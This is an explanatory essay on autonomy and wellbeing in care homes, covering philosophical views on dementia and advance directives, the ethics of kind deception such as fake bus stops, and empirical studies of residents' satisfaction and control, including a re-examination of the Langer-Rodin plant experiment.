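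Agnieszka Jaworska thinks both sides overlook that many patients can still hold genuine values. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Jaworska, divides Dworkin's idea of autonomy into the ability to hold genuine values and the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's often damages the second ability before the first. A woman in the middle stages may be certain that helping other people is good but forget, halfway across the room, whom she was going to help.

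Jaworska argues that as long as a patient can hold values, her present interests have authority, and whoever decides for her should help her act on them. The entry gives the example of a woman who once valued independence above everything and did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's. She has since lost that commitment but still values her family, and so has a strong interest in living. The woman's position resembles that of Collopy's patient with arthritis, who can make decisions but needs help carrying them out.

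The niece would therefore have to find out what Mrs White values now. If it matters to her that Joan gets her tea before it goes cold, and she worries when Joan is ill, the friendship probably expresses a value and is a reason to stay. She might also enjoy the singing but keep trying to find somewhere to be alone. Privacy would then still matter to her, which an approach that considered only her enjoyment would miss. Jaworska's view could in that case favour the flat, even if Mrs White seemed more cheerful in the lounge.

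In practice, it is hard to tell whether a person values something or only likes it. Doctors usually assess four abilities when judging whether a patient can make a decision: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice. Harcarik, Kim and Millum, in *The ability to value*, propose adding the ability to value, but note that there is no consensus on how to include values without penalising patients whose values are unusual. Smebye, Kirkevold and Engedal, in *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy*, suggest looking for values that stay consistent and that the person can rank.

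One study looked at nine Norwegians in their eighties with moderate dementia, all of whom wished to live at home. One was already in a nursing home and strongly wanted to leave. The researchers found that people accepted a great deal of dependence in order to stay in their own homes and live by their values. Mrs I, for example, was a widow who had lived for fifty years in a house with a view and many happy memories. Nurses came two or three times a day to help her wash, eat and take her medication. The study supports Jaworska's claim that such values can last well into the illness. It doesn't show how common such values are, because the researchers chose only people who wanted to live at home and could say so. They interviewed relatives and carers but only observed the people with dementia.

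### When neither side has the whole say

Later philosophers have mostly tried to decide how much weight each perspective should have. In 2004, Seana Shiffrin argued for a less demanding standard of autonomy than Jaworska's. She thinks autonomy matters partly because it lets people control their own experience by making choices, which they can do without holding any deep values. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it provides. On these views, Mrs White's refusal when her niece fetches her coat carries some weight, even if she can't explain it.

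On the other side, *Navigating dementia and delirium* argues that Margo's directive should prevail partly because her happiness may not last. Delirium, a sudden state of severe confusion, could end it within days. This argument applies better to refusing treatment in advance than to choosing where to live, because if Mrs White became unhappy in the home, her niece could reconsider.

Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, thinks people should generally enforce directives, but that vague ones leave room for judgement. The person deciding may then reconsider the patient's life as a whole, including what her character with dementia adds to it. Mrs White's note is vague, and she may have been picturing a forty-bed ward rather than a small house where she has a friend.

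Jaworska has also argued that a patient's most vital present interests can outweigh even serious earlier ones, since a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life. That reasoning is strongest for Margo, who would lose everything if she died. Mrs White would lose only Joan and the singing if she left, but staying also does less harm to her earlier values, because her niece can do a lot to honour them inside the home, such as finding her a single room, bringing the husband's books and asking staff to knock. Mrs White should probably stay, provided her niece does these things and keeps checking that she is content.

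### Fake bus stops and other kind lies

Sometimes a resident is calm only because she believes something false. Nursing homes in Germany began putting up fake bus stops more than a decade before *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* (Lorey, 2019) examined the ethics of the practice. The stops stand in corridors or gardens and may have a shelter, a timetable and the standard green and yellow sign. A resident who wants to leave sits down to wait for a bus that never comes, and staff can keep an eye on her.

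Supporters argue that the stops help protect residents from traffic and from getting lost. Without them, homes may give agitated residents antipsychotic drugs, which can cause sedation and infections and increase the risk of death. Practitioners say that residents who use the stops become less restless, and a familiar sign may start a conversation about old journeys. But Lorey found no studies of the benefits or risks, so the evidence consists of impressions from people who also find the stops convenient.

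Critics object to the deception and its effects. A resident who realises that the stop is fake may be distressed and stop trusting the staff. One who never realises may become more confused, and she can't choose to leave a deception she doesn't recognise. Visitors can also see who has been fooled. Lorey accepts the stops if they are meant to benefit residents, not save staff time, and if staff abandon them at the first sign of harm. She prefers less realistic designs, perhaps a comfortable corner with travel pictures that anyone might enjoy.

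Smaller lies are common. Lorey cites research in which more than 90% of carers said they occasionally lied to people with dementia. *Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity* notes that people often defend such lies as being in the person's best interests. In a study Lorey cites, people with dementia had reservations about lying but thought it acceptable in some circumstances. The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advises carers to start as close to the whole truth as they can and move towards an untruth only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. Dresser similarly argues in *A Tangled Web* (2021) that kind deception can be justified, but that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help.

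Whole settings can mislead too. Justice Everywhere's *'Truman Care' for Dementia* describes a home near Bristol with a recreated 1950s high street, including a pub and a post office. A resident may enjoy the street as scenery without believing it is real, so it need not deceive her the way a fake bus stop does.

On Dworkin's view, a lie would be against the interests of a woman who had always hated being lied to, even if she never found out. If only her present experience counted, the main objection would be the risk of distressing her. On Jaworska's view, it matters why she wants the bus. If she thinks her children are waiting for her, she still values looking after them, and a phone call to her daughter would respond to that better than a bench. Staff should also be careful about what they infer from her calm, because waiting quietly for a bus home doesn't show that she is content to stay.

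### Standards a person no longer holds

Irene's case is easier in one respect, because she is lucid. Suppose that at 80 she swore never to let anyone else manage her money, and at 110 she is glad that the staff do it. Even Dworkin's argument would not hold her to the oath, since he accepts that a Jehovah's Witness who earlier refused blood should get it if he asks for it while lucid. Dresser and Jaworska give present interests more weight than Dworkin does, so none of the three provides grounds to overrule a lucid, contented person because of her past values. They give even less support to overruling her because a visitor is horrified by the home, since Dworkin's argument appeals only to the patient's own earlier standards.

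People may still ask whether Mrs White's life has gone well. She forgot that she cared about privacy but never decided that it was unimportant, so her old view keeps some force. Someone who changes her mind after thinking again has replaced her old standard with a new one. Judging her by the old one would be like telling a former believer that her life is going badly because she has stopped praying.

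Irene may be somewhere between the two. Over thirty years, her wish to run her own affairs could fade from disuse without her ever reconsidering it, and her contentment might be an adaptive preference. Her earlier values would be a good reason to raise the question with her. A friend could read her the oath she swore at 80, explain what managing her money would involve now, and ask whether she still thinks she was right. If Irene laughs and says she was a stubborn woman, that is a better guide to her welfare than the oath. Mrs White's niece can also read the note aloud to her, but Mrs White may not understand that she wrote it.

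## What people expect of care homes and what residents report

Mrs White dreaded care homes and then liked one. Surveys can show how common the dread is. Finding out how often people like a home once they live there is harder, because residents differ from other old people in many ways, but researchers have tried in several studies.

### Where people say they want to live

In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,259 Americans aged 65 and over, all living at home without a carer, what they would prefer to do if they could no longer live there without one. Sixty per cent would stay at home and have someone care for them there, 18% would move into assisted living and 11% would move in with a relative. Only 1% chose a nursing home, according to the fuller list of answers in SSRS's *Most older adults who live at home want to age in place*. The survey left out people already in nursing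 homes, because Pew Research Center can't survey them. Including them would hardly have changed the result, since only 3% of Americans aged 65 and over live in group settings of any kind.

The question doesn't mention cost, or how many hours the carer would stay. Someone who answers "at home" may be comparing an average nursing home with a kind, affordable carer who is always there.

Survey questions that don't mention care are even harder to interpret. AARP (2024) found that 75% of Americans aged 50 and over want to stay in their current home as they age. Böckerman, Johansson and Saarni (2012), in *Institutionalisation and subjective wellbeing for old-age individuals*, suspect that policymakers confuse a wish to live at home with a wish to be healthy enough to live at home. Some of AARP's respondents may mostly have been expressing the second wish.

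A survey from August 2026 asked 1,391 people aged 60 to 90 about moving into a home. Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Are Meeting Practical Needs, But Need To Do Better* (2026) reports that 42% named less privacy as a big disadvantage, 36% named giving up control over daily life, 35% named losing independence, and 35% named leaving their home and neighbourhood. However, 37% liked the idea of having no house to maintain, 30% liked having help available if their needs changed, and 26% saw more chances to make friends. About 54% thought such places met people's practical needs, but only 34% thought they met personal needs such as privacy and independence.

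A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care, commissioned that survey, and the article doesn't clearly separate nursing homes from other kinds of senior living. Only 7% of the respondents thought they might need to move within two years, so most were judging a place they didn't expect to live in soon. Still, their complaints have little to do with dirt, neglect or bad food. Many of them seem to expect a home to be comfortable and to dislike it anyway, for much the same reasons philosophers give for worrying about Irene.

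### Preferring death to a nursing home

For *Quality of life related to fear of falling and hip fracture*, Salkeld, Cameron and colleagues (2000) interviewed women aged 75 and over who lived in their own homes in the northern suburbs of Sydney and were at high risk of breaking a hip. Of the 194 women whose answers they analysed, 80% would rather be dead than break a hip badly and move to a nursing home.

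The researchers used a method called time trade-off. A woman imagines living for ten years in some state of poor health and then dying. The interviewer offers her a shorter life in full health and varies its length until she finds the two lives equally good. If four healthy years seem as good to her as ten in the poor state, that state has a value of 0.4. Women aged 85 and over imagined five years instead of ten.

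The interviewer described four women of about the respondent's own age:

| Name | Her situation | Average value | Healthy years worth ten of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | Active and well in her own home | 1 (by definition) | 10 |
| Mary | In her own home, but scared of falling again | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Jean | In her own home after a hip fracture, walking with a stick | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Elizabeth | In a nursing home after a hip fracture | 0.05 | 0.5 |

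The 80% are the women who gave Elizabeth's life a value of zero, meaning they would give up all ten years to avoid it. Answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the interview with 36 of the women three weeks later, and nearly three-quarters of the women said the questions were easy or fairly easy.

Salkeld and colleagues think the biggest threat is the loss of independence, dignity and possessions that comes with moving to a nursing home. But the description of Elizabeth includes much more than the move. She can't shower or dress without a nurse, walks short distances with a frame, has given up her garden and her community work, and lives away from her friends. Her leg sometimes aches at night. She has also become anxious and is easily upset, so the women learn that she is unhappy before they decide what her life is worth. Nobody asked them about a woman with the same injuries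 who had settled in and found a friend like Joan.

Jean lives at home but is in pain, frustrated and often tearful about what she can no longer do. The women still valued her life at six times Elizabeth's, so they must have minded something about the nursing home or about needing so much more help. The study can't show which, because Elizabeth's case combines the two.

Some of the women's reasons also had little to do with Elizabeth's welfare. They often said they were living on borrowed time and had had a fair innings, and they didn't want to live longer at the expense of younger people. A woman could think that and still believe that Elizabeth's life was worth living.

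About a quarter of the women had broken a hip before, and their answers were no different from the others'. But every woman in the study lived in her own home, so those who had broken a hip had recovered roughly as Jean did, and their answers don't show whether the dread lasts once a woman is living as Elizabeth did. The study left out the women who could have described that life, those who had moved to a nursing home after breaking a hip. According to a local audit that the researchers cite, 22% of women who were living at home when they broke a hip moved to a nursing home within a year.

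At Elizabeth's value of 0.05, Irene's sixty years in the home would be worth only three years of free life, far fewer than the ten she would have in her flat. For the women who answered zero, no number of years in the home would be enough. These values are probably far too low for Irene, who has no aching leg and no trouble dressing. Nobody seems to have asked people about a case like hers, although it would be easy to describe a woman with Anne's health living where Elizabeth lives and ask the same question.

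Seriously ill people seem less sure that a nursing home is worse than death. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a University of Pennsylvania blog post, describes a survey of 180 hospital patients by Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern in 2015 and 2016. The patients, who were 60 or older and had illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure, rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reports that more than half rated living in a nursing home as better than death, while the rest rated it as no better than death.

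The patients feared some of the conditions that put people in nursing homes more than the homes themselves. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% rated incontinence as equal to death or worse, and 53.9% gave the same rating to needing care around the clock. More than three-quarters thought being at home all day was better than death. These findings are not very alarming for Irene, who is continent and needs no care. Nursing homes were still unpopular with these patients, nearly half of whom rated living in one as no better than death.

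### Comparing residents with people at home

Surveys used to check these fears miss many residents. *Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents* followed 120,238 residents for five years, during which 20% lost the capacity to make decisions and 13.4% lost the ability to communicate. The residents who can still answer are usually sicker than people their age living at home, so comparisons between the two groups depend heavily on which health differences researchers adjust for.

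Böckerman and colleagues analysed a Finnish national health survey that asked people how satisfied they had recently been with their lives as a whole. In the raw figures, people at home were more satisfied than residents of institutions. The gap shrank when the researchers took chronic illnesses into account. It reversed when they added a broader score for health and everyday functioning, with residents of old-age homes more satisfied than people at home with similar health, age and income. Residents of sheltered housing were about as satisfied as people at home.

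The researchers suggest that waiting lists explain this. Finnish municipalities subsidise and ration places in old-age homes, so some people frail enough for a home are always waiting in flats where they can't cope. If that is right, the residents were doing well compared with people who badly needed to move. A woman who couldn't reach her own toilet might well feel better in a home, but that is little help in judging Irene's case, because she could manage a flat perfectly well.

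The adjustment itself is also a problem, because the health score covers 15 aspects of a person's condition, including depression, distress and vitality. If a home makes its residents depressed, their scores fall, the researchers compare them with equally depressed people living at home, and the harm disappears from the comparison. The sign of the result changed only when this score entered the calculation. The Finnish study gives good reason to doubt that raw figures can separate the effects of illness from those of homes, but it does not prove that old-age homes make people happier.

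Schoenmaeckers (2023), in *Institutionalization and subjective wellbeing in Europe*, extended the comparison to other European countries, among people aged 65 and over who had trouble with at least one basic daily activity. Nursing home residents were about 8% less satisfied with their lives than people living at home, or roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. Adjusting for money, health and disability cut the gap to 1%, which could easily be chance, though a gap remained in southern Europe, where fewer old people live in nursing homes. But when Schoenmaeckers matched residents with similar people at home, the residents still felt worse. In most regions the difference was larger for men, younger residents, people with more children, and people with a spouse, who presumably had more to lose by leaving home.

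Two Chinese studies suggest that having company is a large part of the explanation. In *Living arrangements and life satisfaction*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2020) interviewed 215 older people in Fuzhou, none with cognitive impairment. On a 20-point scale of life satisfaction, the 101 nursing home residents averaged 11.19, compared with 13.65 for the 114 people living in the community. Residents also had less support from other people and a weaker sense that their lives had meaning.

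The researchers then estimated how much of the 2.46-point gap these differences could explain. Weaker social support accounted for 0.79 points and a weaker sense of meaning for 0.53. Another 0.28 points were associated with a weaker drive to look for meaning, though that estimate is uncertain. The remaining 0.85 points were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues conclude that living in a nursing home did not itself cause poor life satisfaction.

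If moving into a home cuts a woman off from her friends and leaves her with nothing to do that matters to her, then the home has made her less satisfied, and the study shows how. The result would rule out the home as the cause only if the residents had been just as isolated before they arrived. They may have been, since only 24% of them were married, against 65% of the others, but a single round of interviews can't show whether they were. The finding is more encouraging for anyone designing a home, because residents could in principle keep their friends and a purpose.

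Zheng and Ni (2025), in *Living arrangements, health outcomes, and the buffering role of social capital*, used a national survey of 9,669 older Chinese people, including 312 in nursing homes. Compared with people who lived with their families, nursing home residents scored 1.31 points higher on a depression scale from 10 to 50, and people who lived alone scored 1.63 points higher, after adjustment for health, money and other differences. By this measure, a nursing home seems worse than living with family but no worse than living alone, which is the alternative that Irene and Mrs White have. Regular visits from children reduced the extra depression among residents. Part of that extra depression may be specific to China, because traditional Chinese morality expects children to look after their parents, and neighbours may take a move to a nursing home as a sign that the family has fallen out.

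Hardly any of these residents were as fit as Irene. The group most like her is in Quebec. For *Adults Aged 75+ Happy in Conventional Dwelling or Independent Living Facility*, Levasseur, Naud and colleagues (2025) surveyed 979 people there, with an average age of 82. About half lived in ordinary homes and the rest in independent living facilities, which offer services such as meals, security and recreation. Everyone could carry out daily activities without help. Happiness was similar in both settings, for women and for men.

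This is good evidence that communal meals and neighbours of one's own age don't make healthy old people unhappy. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of handing over one's decisions, since people in independent living generally run their own lives. Levasseur and colleagues cite older Canadian women who became more socially active after such a move, despite having less control over things like what they ate, but Irene has given up much more control than they did.

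*Health-related quality of life among nursing home residents* found that residents of the Haus der Barmherzigkeit homes in Austria rated most aspects of their lives fairly well but rated autonomy lowest of everything they were asked about. They reported a better quality of life than one comparison group of older people living outside the homes, except in their surroundings and autonomy, even though they had more chronic illness. Their quality of life was lower than that of older Austrians in general, who were younger, healthier and better educated.

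### Before and after the move

The best way to find the effect of moving into a nursing home would be to follow the same people before and after the move. Bom and colleagues came close to this in the Netherlands by linking responses to two national health surveys, from 2012 and 2016, to official records of when each person entered a nursing home. Each of the 2,255 respondents answered only once, but some happened to answer in the year before they moved in and others in the 18 months afterwards, so the researchers could compare people at different points before and after admission.

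This is called an event study, which works only if the people at each point are alike. The researchers divided respondents into five groups, one for each six-month period, and gave some respondents more weight than others so that the groups matched in health, use of care, income and household in the months before admission. They also adjusted for age, sex, marital status, hospital stays and several kinds of medication. Everyone in the study was going to enter a home or had just entered one, so the comparison excludes old people who will never need one.

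| Measure | Before the move | Rise in the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (3 or more counts as lonely, 9 or more as severely lonely) | Average above 5 | 1.1 points |
| Anxiety and depression (above 15 is a moderate risk, above 30 a high one) | Average in the moderate range | 2.3 points |
| Inadequate control over one's life (above 22 counts as inadequate) | Average above 22 | 1.5 points |

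A higher score is worse on all three measures. The last one measures perceived control, meaning how far people believe their own actions affect what happens to them. The rises are not trivial. Other research finds that old people's sense of control worsens by about one point after an event such as a relative's financial crisis. Emotional loneliness accounted for 0.7 points of the rise in loneliness, and losing a spouse raises emotional loneliness by one to two points.

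After six months, the scores returned to their levels just before the move. The researchers found no sign that residents who had been there longer had given up on life. Anxiety and perceived control had been worsening in the year before admission, and both stopped worsening about six months after it, although residents' physical limitations kept increasing. If the earlier decline would have continued at home, the move may have slightly reduced anxiety and depression. Bom and colleagues can't say whether residents adapted, benefited from their new surroundings or received better medical treatment.

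Control is the most important measure for a life like Irene's, but its recovery is the least certain finding. In the raw averages, loneliness and anxiety came back down but inadequate control did not, and its return to earlier levels appears only after statistical adjustment. Also, just one of the two surveys included the control questions, so fewer people answered them.

The study also covers only people who stayed for at least a year. The results were similar when the researchers included stays of six months or more, but this still leaves out people who died in their first months, when residents felt worst.

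Another weakness is that few of the 2,255 respondents had moved into a home. The study includes 729 people interviewed in the six months before admission but only 187 from the six months after, and 123 who had lived in a home for a year or more. New residents were probably much less likely to fill in the survey. The researchers think this had little effect on the results, because the groups were equally healthy before they moved. But the results would still be skewed if the people who became most confused or miserable after moving were the ones who didn't reply. Care staff may also have helped some respondents with their answers, and a resident might not want to tell an aide that she feels powerless.

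Dutch conditions probably made the move easier too. Home care was cheap and widely available, there was almost no wait for a nursing home, and many people who qualified for a place delayed taking it or never took it. So queues like the Finnish ones can't explain the result, but choice might. Many of these residents had some say in when they moved, and a woman whose son had forced her to move in might not have recovered within six months.

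### Why people may predict badly

Few people in the American and Australian surveys wanted to live in a nursing home, yet the Dutch residents felt about the same six months after moving as they had before. One explanation is that people are poor at predicting how they will feel (affective forecasting), a problem Dresser raised about advance directives. Rubin gives the same warning about the Philadelphia patients in CHIBE's post, because most of them were not living with the conditions they rated.

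Rubin also mentions the focusing effect, in which people overestimate the importance of whatever they are asked about. Asked about a nursing home, Mrs White dreads the shared lounge and the locked door, and overlooks that most of an ordinary day there would have nothing to do with them. She would still listen to her radio programme and get telephone calls from her niece, and she would no longer lie awake wondering whether she could get up if she fell.

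People also adapt to care homes as they learn which aide is gentle and which table is quiet. Those imagining the move tend to picture the first week, when it is at its worst, and assume the rest will be like it. The Dutch figures, which show a bad first half-year followed by a recovery, fit this well.

Disabled people rate their own lives higher than other people expect, a similar gap that researchers call the disability paradox. Part of the explanation may be that outsiders predict badly and disabled people adapt. If so, disabled people's own ratings are more trustworthy than outsiders' expectations.

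People may also start using the scale differently. A woman living in her own flat might compare herself with a friend who still drives and rate her satisfaction with life six out of ten. After moving into a care home, she might compare herself with a resident who no longer recognises her own children and say eight, although her days are no better. Some questions make this more likely. One item on the Chinese depression scale is whether people are bothered by things that don't usually bother them, and someone who has been bothered by the same things for ten years could truthfully say no.

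If a resident's standards have dropped because the home offers so little, her answers also raise the problem of adaptive preferences.

The paradox fits the Dutch nursing homes less well than it first seems to. It describes people who say their lives are good when outsiders doubt it, but these residents said, on average, that they were lonely and had too little control over their lives. Outsiders were right that residents often feel bad. They seem to have been wrong mainly about the cause, since people about to move in felt just as bad at home.

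People sometimes refuse to enter a home because of how they want to live, rather than how they expect to feel there. Some of the Sydney women's answers may have expressed such a preference, as Mrs White's note did, and the Dutch recovery gives those women little reason to change it.

### Returning to a low level

Bom and colleagues say their results undermine the argument that frail people should stay at home as long as possible because they feel better there. That seems fair, but the finding that moving in did no lasting harm does not support the claim that life in a care home is good.

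The people about to move were already doing badly. They were 85 on average and in poor health, and many had recently been in hospital. Their average loneliness score was above 5, a level that only people aged 95 and over reached in the general older population. A return to that level means that after a year in the home, a typical resident was still lonely, felt short of control and had a moderate risk of anxiety or depression.

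On average, the residents were no less lonely in a nursing home than at home. This is surprising, because a nursing home has staff at night, other people at every meal and organised activities, which should have helped someone who had spent a year alone in a flat she could barely cross. Perhaps assigned company does little to relieve loneliness, or perhaps no home can make up for the losses of old age, such as a husband's death or failing hearing.

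Unlike most of the Dutch residents, Irene would probably have had good scores before she moved, because at 80 she is healthy and clear-headed, and she was running her own life. If she too felt worse for six months, she might then return to her earlier level, as the Dutch residents did. Or she might settle at the level that is usual among residents, which for her would be a large and lasting loss. We can't tell from the Dutch data which would happen, because so few of the people in the study started at a high level.

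They also stop at 18 months, and a person may adapt to a new place within half a year but still grow tired of it after ten years.

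## Experiments that gave residents more choice

The Dutch residents felt they had too little control over their lives, and many were also lonely and anxious. Feeling powerless may have made them anxious, or poor health may have caused both feelings. Researchers can test this by giving some residents more control than others and seeing whether those residents do better.

### Why a life without decisions might cause decline

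Part of the idea came from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. The psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs the same amount of electric shock. Dogs in one group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, but the other dogs had no control over the shocks. Each dog was then put in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon jumped, but most of the others stayed where they were. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness, because these dogs seemed to have learned that nothing they did would help.

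In 2016 they reversed part of this explanation. Later brain research had persuaded them that passivity is an animal's normal reaction to prolonged bad events, and that the animal learns from experience that it has control. Under both explanations, an animal used to having control is less likely to give up.

A nursing home resident might give up in the same way if aides always tell her to wait. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many residents were frail partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, some of the damage might be reversible. Research on memory loss by Langer and her colleagues at Yale also supports this idea. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), old people remembered more when researchers rewarded them with small gifts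 or got to know them personally.

The dogs are a poor model for Irene, though, because she isn't suffering anything she wants to stop. The singer comes at three whatever she does, but the visit doesn't hurt her as the shocks hurt the dogs. We need separate evidence on whether people also decline when they can't control the good things in their lives.

### Two floors in Connecticut

Langer and Rodin ran their experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. They chose two floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor would get which treatment. The home's administrator called a meeting on each floor and gave a different talk at each.

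| | Fourth floor, 47 residents | Second floor, 44 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | You are responsible for yourselves | The staff are responsible for you |
| Rooms | Residents decide how to arrange their furniture | Staff have tried to make the rooms nice |
| Plants | Residents choose whether to have one, pick it and look after it | Every resident gets one, and nurses look after it |
| Film | Residents choose which of two nights to go, if either | Staff tell residents which night to go |

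The administrator repeated the message to each resident a few days later. Residents answered questions a week before the talks and again three weeks after, and nurses rated the residents both times.

The nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents they rated had improved, and that 71% of those on the second floor had become more debilitated in three weeks. Fourth-floor residents were also more likely to go to the film. Ten of them entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one resident from the second floor.

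The residents' own answers changed much less. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The gap between these changes is about half a point on an eight-point scale, and the comparison includes only 45 of the 91 residents. The nurses didn't know what the experiment was testing, but those on the second floor had to water the plants and may have guessed that something was going on.

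It is also unclear which talk had the effect, because there was no comparison floor where the administrator gave no talk. The fourth-floor talk may have helped residents, the second-floor talk may have discouraged them, or both. The second possibility matters for Irene because second-floor residents were told that kind staff would take care of everything, which is roughly what she hears in her home.

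### Did choice keep people alive?

Rodin and Langer went back to the home 18 months later and reported in 1977 that the fourth-floor residents were still doing better than the comparison group. Nurses rated them more highly, their health had held up better, and they had died at half the rate. In the 18 months before the experiment, the death rate for the whole home had been 25%.

| | Residents | Deaths in 18 months | Death rate |
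|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor (own responsibility) | 47 | 7 | 14.9% |
| Second floor (staff responsibility) | 44 | 13 | 29.5% |
| Both floors | 91 | 20 | 22.0% |

Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score measures the size of a difference relative to those that chance alone usually produces. If the talks had no effect, chance would produce a score at least that far from zero less than twice in a thousand experiments. But in 1978 they published a correction that lowered the score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant". Hall quotes the correction in *Hotels and houseplants*, an article in a sceptics' magazine.

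Anyone with a calculator can check this from the table:

1. The death rates differ by 14.7 percentage points.
2. If the talks had no effect, the best estimate of the death rate on both floors is 22%. The typical chance difference between groups of 47 and 44 people, called the standard error, is then √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/47 + 1/44)), or about 8.7 percentage points.
3. Dividing 14.7 by 8.7 gives a z-score of 1.69. Rounding the death rates to 15% and 30% first gives the published 1.73.

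Researchers usually want a score of at least 1.96, which chance produces in about 5 of every 100 experiments. Chance produces a score of at least 1.7 in eight or nine of every 100. The famous finding is also fragile because it depends on so few deaths. If both floors had had the same death rate, about ten residents would have died on each. Instead, about three more than that died on one floor and about three fewer on the other.

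The data also can't confirm Hall's conclusion that choice had no true effect on mortality. By the usual calculation, they are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of more than three-quarters to a rise of about 15%. The clinical psychologist James Coyne more cautiously describes any effect on mortality in such a small study as probably spurious.

Few people seem to have noticed the correction. Coyne counted 848 scholarly citations for the plant study and six for the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, a column in McKnight's, a trade publication for care providers. Harvard Magazine wrote in 2010 that nearly every introductory psychology course in the country taught the experiment. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still cites it as showing that discretion and responsibility are good for residents' health.

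### One toss of the coin

Even the corrected score is too generous, because the calculation treats the 91 residents as if each had been assigned a talk separately. Langer and Rodin assigned talks by floor. Hall explains that they did this to stop neighbours from comparing notes, a sensible precaution, but it meant that chance decided only which floor heard which talk.

Residents on the same floor share nurses and infections. A bad flu might have reached the second floor that winter but not the fourth, or the fourth floor might have had a night nurse who was unusually quick to spot pneumonia. Either could account for a few deaths, and having more residents on each floor would not have helped, because the same flu or nurse would have affected them too. Even if what residents were told about plants had no effect, one floor was almost certain to have a lower death rate, and there was an even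 chance that it would be the floor that got the talk about responsibility.

If sharing a floor accounted for only 5% of the variation between residents, the 91 people would provide roughly as much information as 28 people assigned individually, and the z-score would fall from 1.73 to just under 1. The true share could be larger or smaller, and it can't be estimated from this study because there was only one floor per treatment.

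Hall also suggests that fitter residents might have lived higher up because they could manage the stairs. This is less convincing, since Langer and Rodin picked floors with similar residents and said that the home gave people whichever room was free. They also compared each resident's later ratings with her earlier ones, so it wouldn't matter if one floor had been happier or had stricter nurses all along. But their design can't rule out the effect of something else that changed on only one floor after the talks.

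In a smaller experiment, 14 residents heard a similar message and were given real opportunities to make choices, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group scored higher afterwards on self-esteem and on how competent they felt (*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*). This makes it more plausible that being told to take charge changes how residents see themselves, but it provides no evidence about health or survival.

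### Visits that residents could control

The psychologist Richard Schulz tested control over something pleasant in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976). He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually and at random to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for about two months:

- The control group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted.
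- The prediction group knew when the student would come and for how long, but had no say in it.
- The random group got visits without warning.
- The fourth group got no visits.

Schulz arranged about the same amount of visiting for the three groups. At the end, residents who could control or predict their visits were healthier, more active and more hopeful than the others. But those who could control their visits did no better than those who could only predict them.

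This is some evidence against the view that residents need control itself. Perhaps they benefited from looking forward to a visit, or from having time to comb their hair and think of something to talk about. Irene's home is extremely predictable, so it may already provide the part of control that does residents good. However, each group had only about ten people, so Schulz could easily have missed a moderate advantage for control. Two months may also be too short to show how the effects of predictability change. In the first year, a resident might enjoy knowing that the singer comes at three, but by the thirtieth year that could be a large part of the boredom.

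Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the same residents for up to three and a half years after the visits stopped. In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978), they found no lasting benefit. The residents who had gained most from the visits declined sharply, while those who had gained nothing stayed fairly stable. One measure was "zest for life", scored from 1 (completely hopeless) to 9 (extremely enthusiastic), according to *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)* in the World Database of Happiness.

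Schulz and Hanusa attributed the apparently lasting gains of Langer and Rodin's residents to the talk in Connecticut, which encouraged people to think of themselves as capable. They could go on thinking so after the researchers left, whereas Schulz's residents had good reason to credit their better weeks to a student, who then left. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence from Connecticut is so weak that the difference between the two groups may not be real.

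The decline also raised an ethical problem, which Schulz and Hanusa discussed. Residents who were given control over the visits could decide almost everything about them except whether they would continue. Other people gave them that control and then took it away, which may have left them worse off than if no student had ever visited. A rule against starting anything that might end would be too strict, because it would also forbid most friendships and all summer volunteering. But researchers who know about this result should at least tell residents at the start when the visits will end, and try to find someone to continue them. The same applies to a care home that gives residents a say during a pilot scheme and drops it when the money runs out.

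Irene has each of her choices only for as long as staff allow it. If they let her choose her pudding, for example, they could stop next week.

### What later trials add

In *Nursing Homes for the Birds* (1983), George Banziger and Sharon Roush put bird feeders outside some residents' windows and made those residents responsible for filling them. The feeders could stay after the study ended. The researchers reported that the residents with feeders became happier, but this too was a small study, and it combined responsibility with something new to watch.

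The largest recent summary, *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), mostly reports correlations. It pooled 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' sense of autonomy and their well-being. In a simple linear model, either measure would account for about 11% of the variation in the other. Feeling controlled had a weaker, negative correlation with overall well-being (−0.16). It was associated with worse psychological well-being (−0.28) but was unrelated to physical well-being (0.02).

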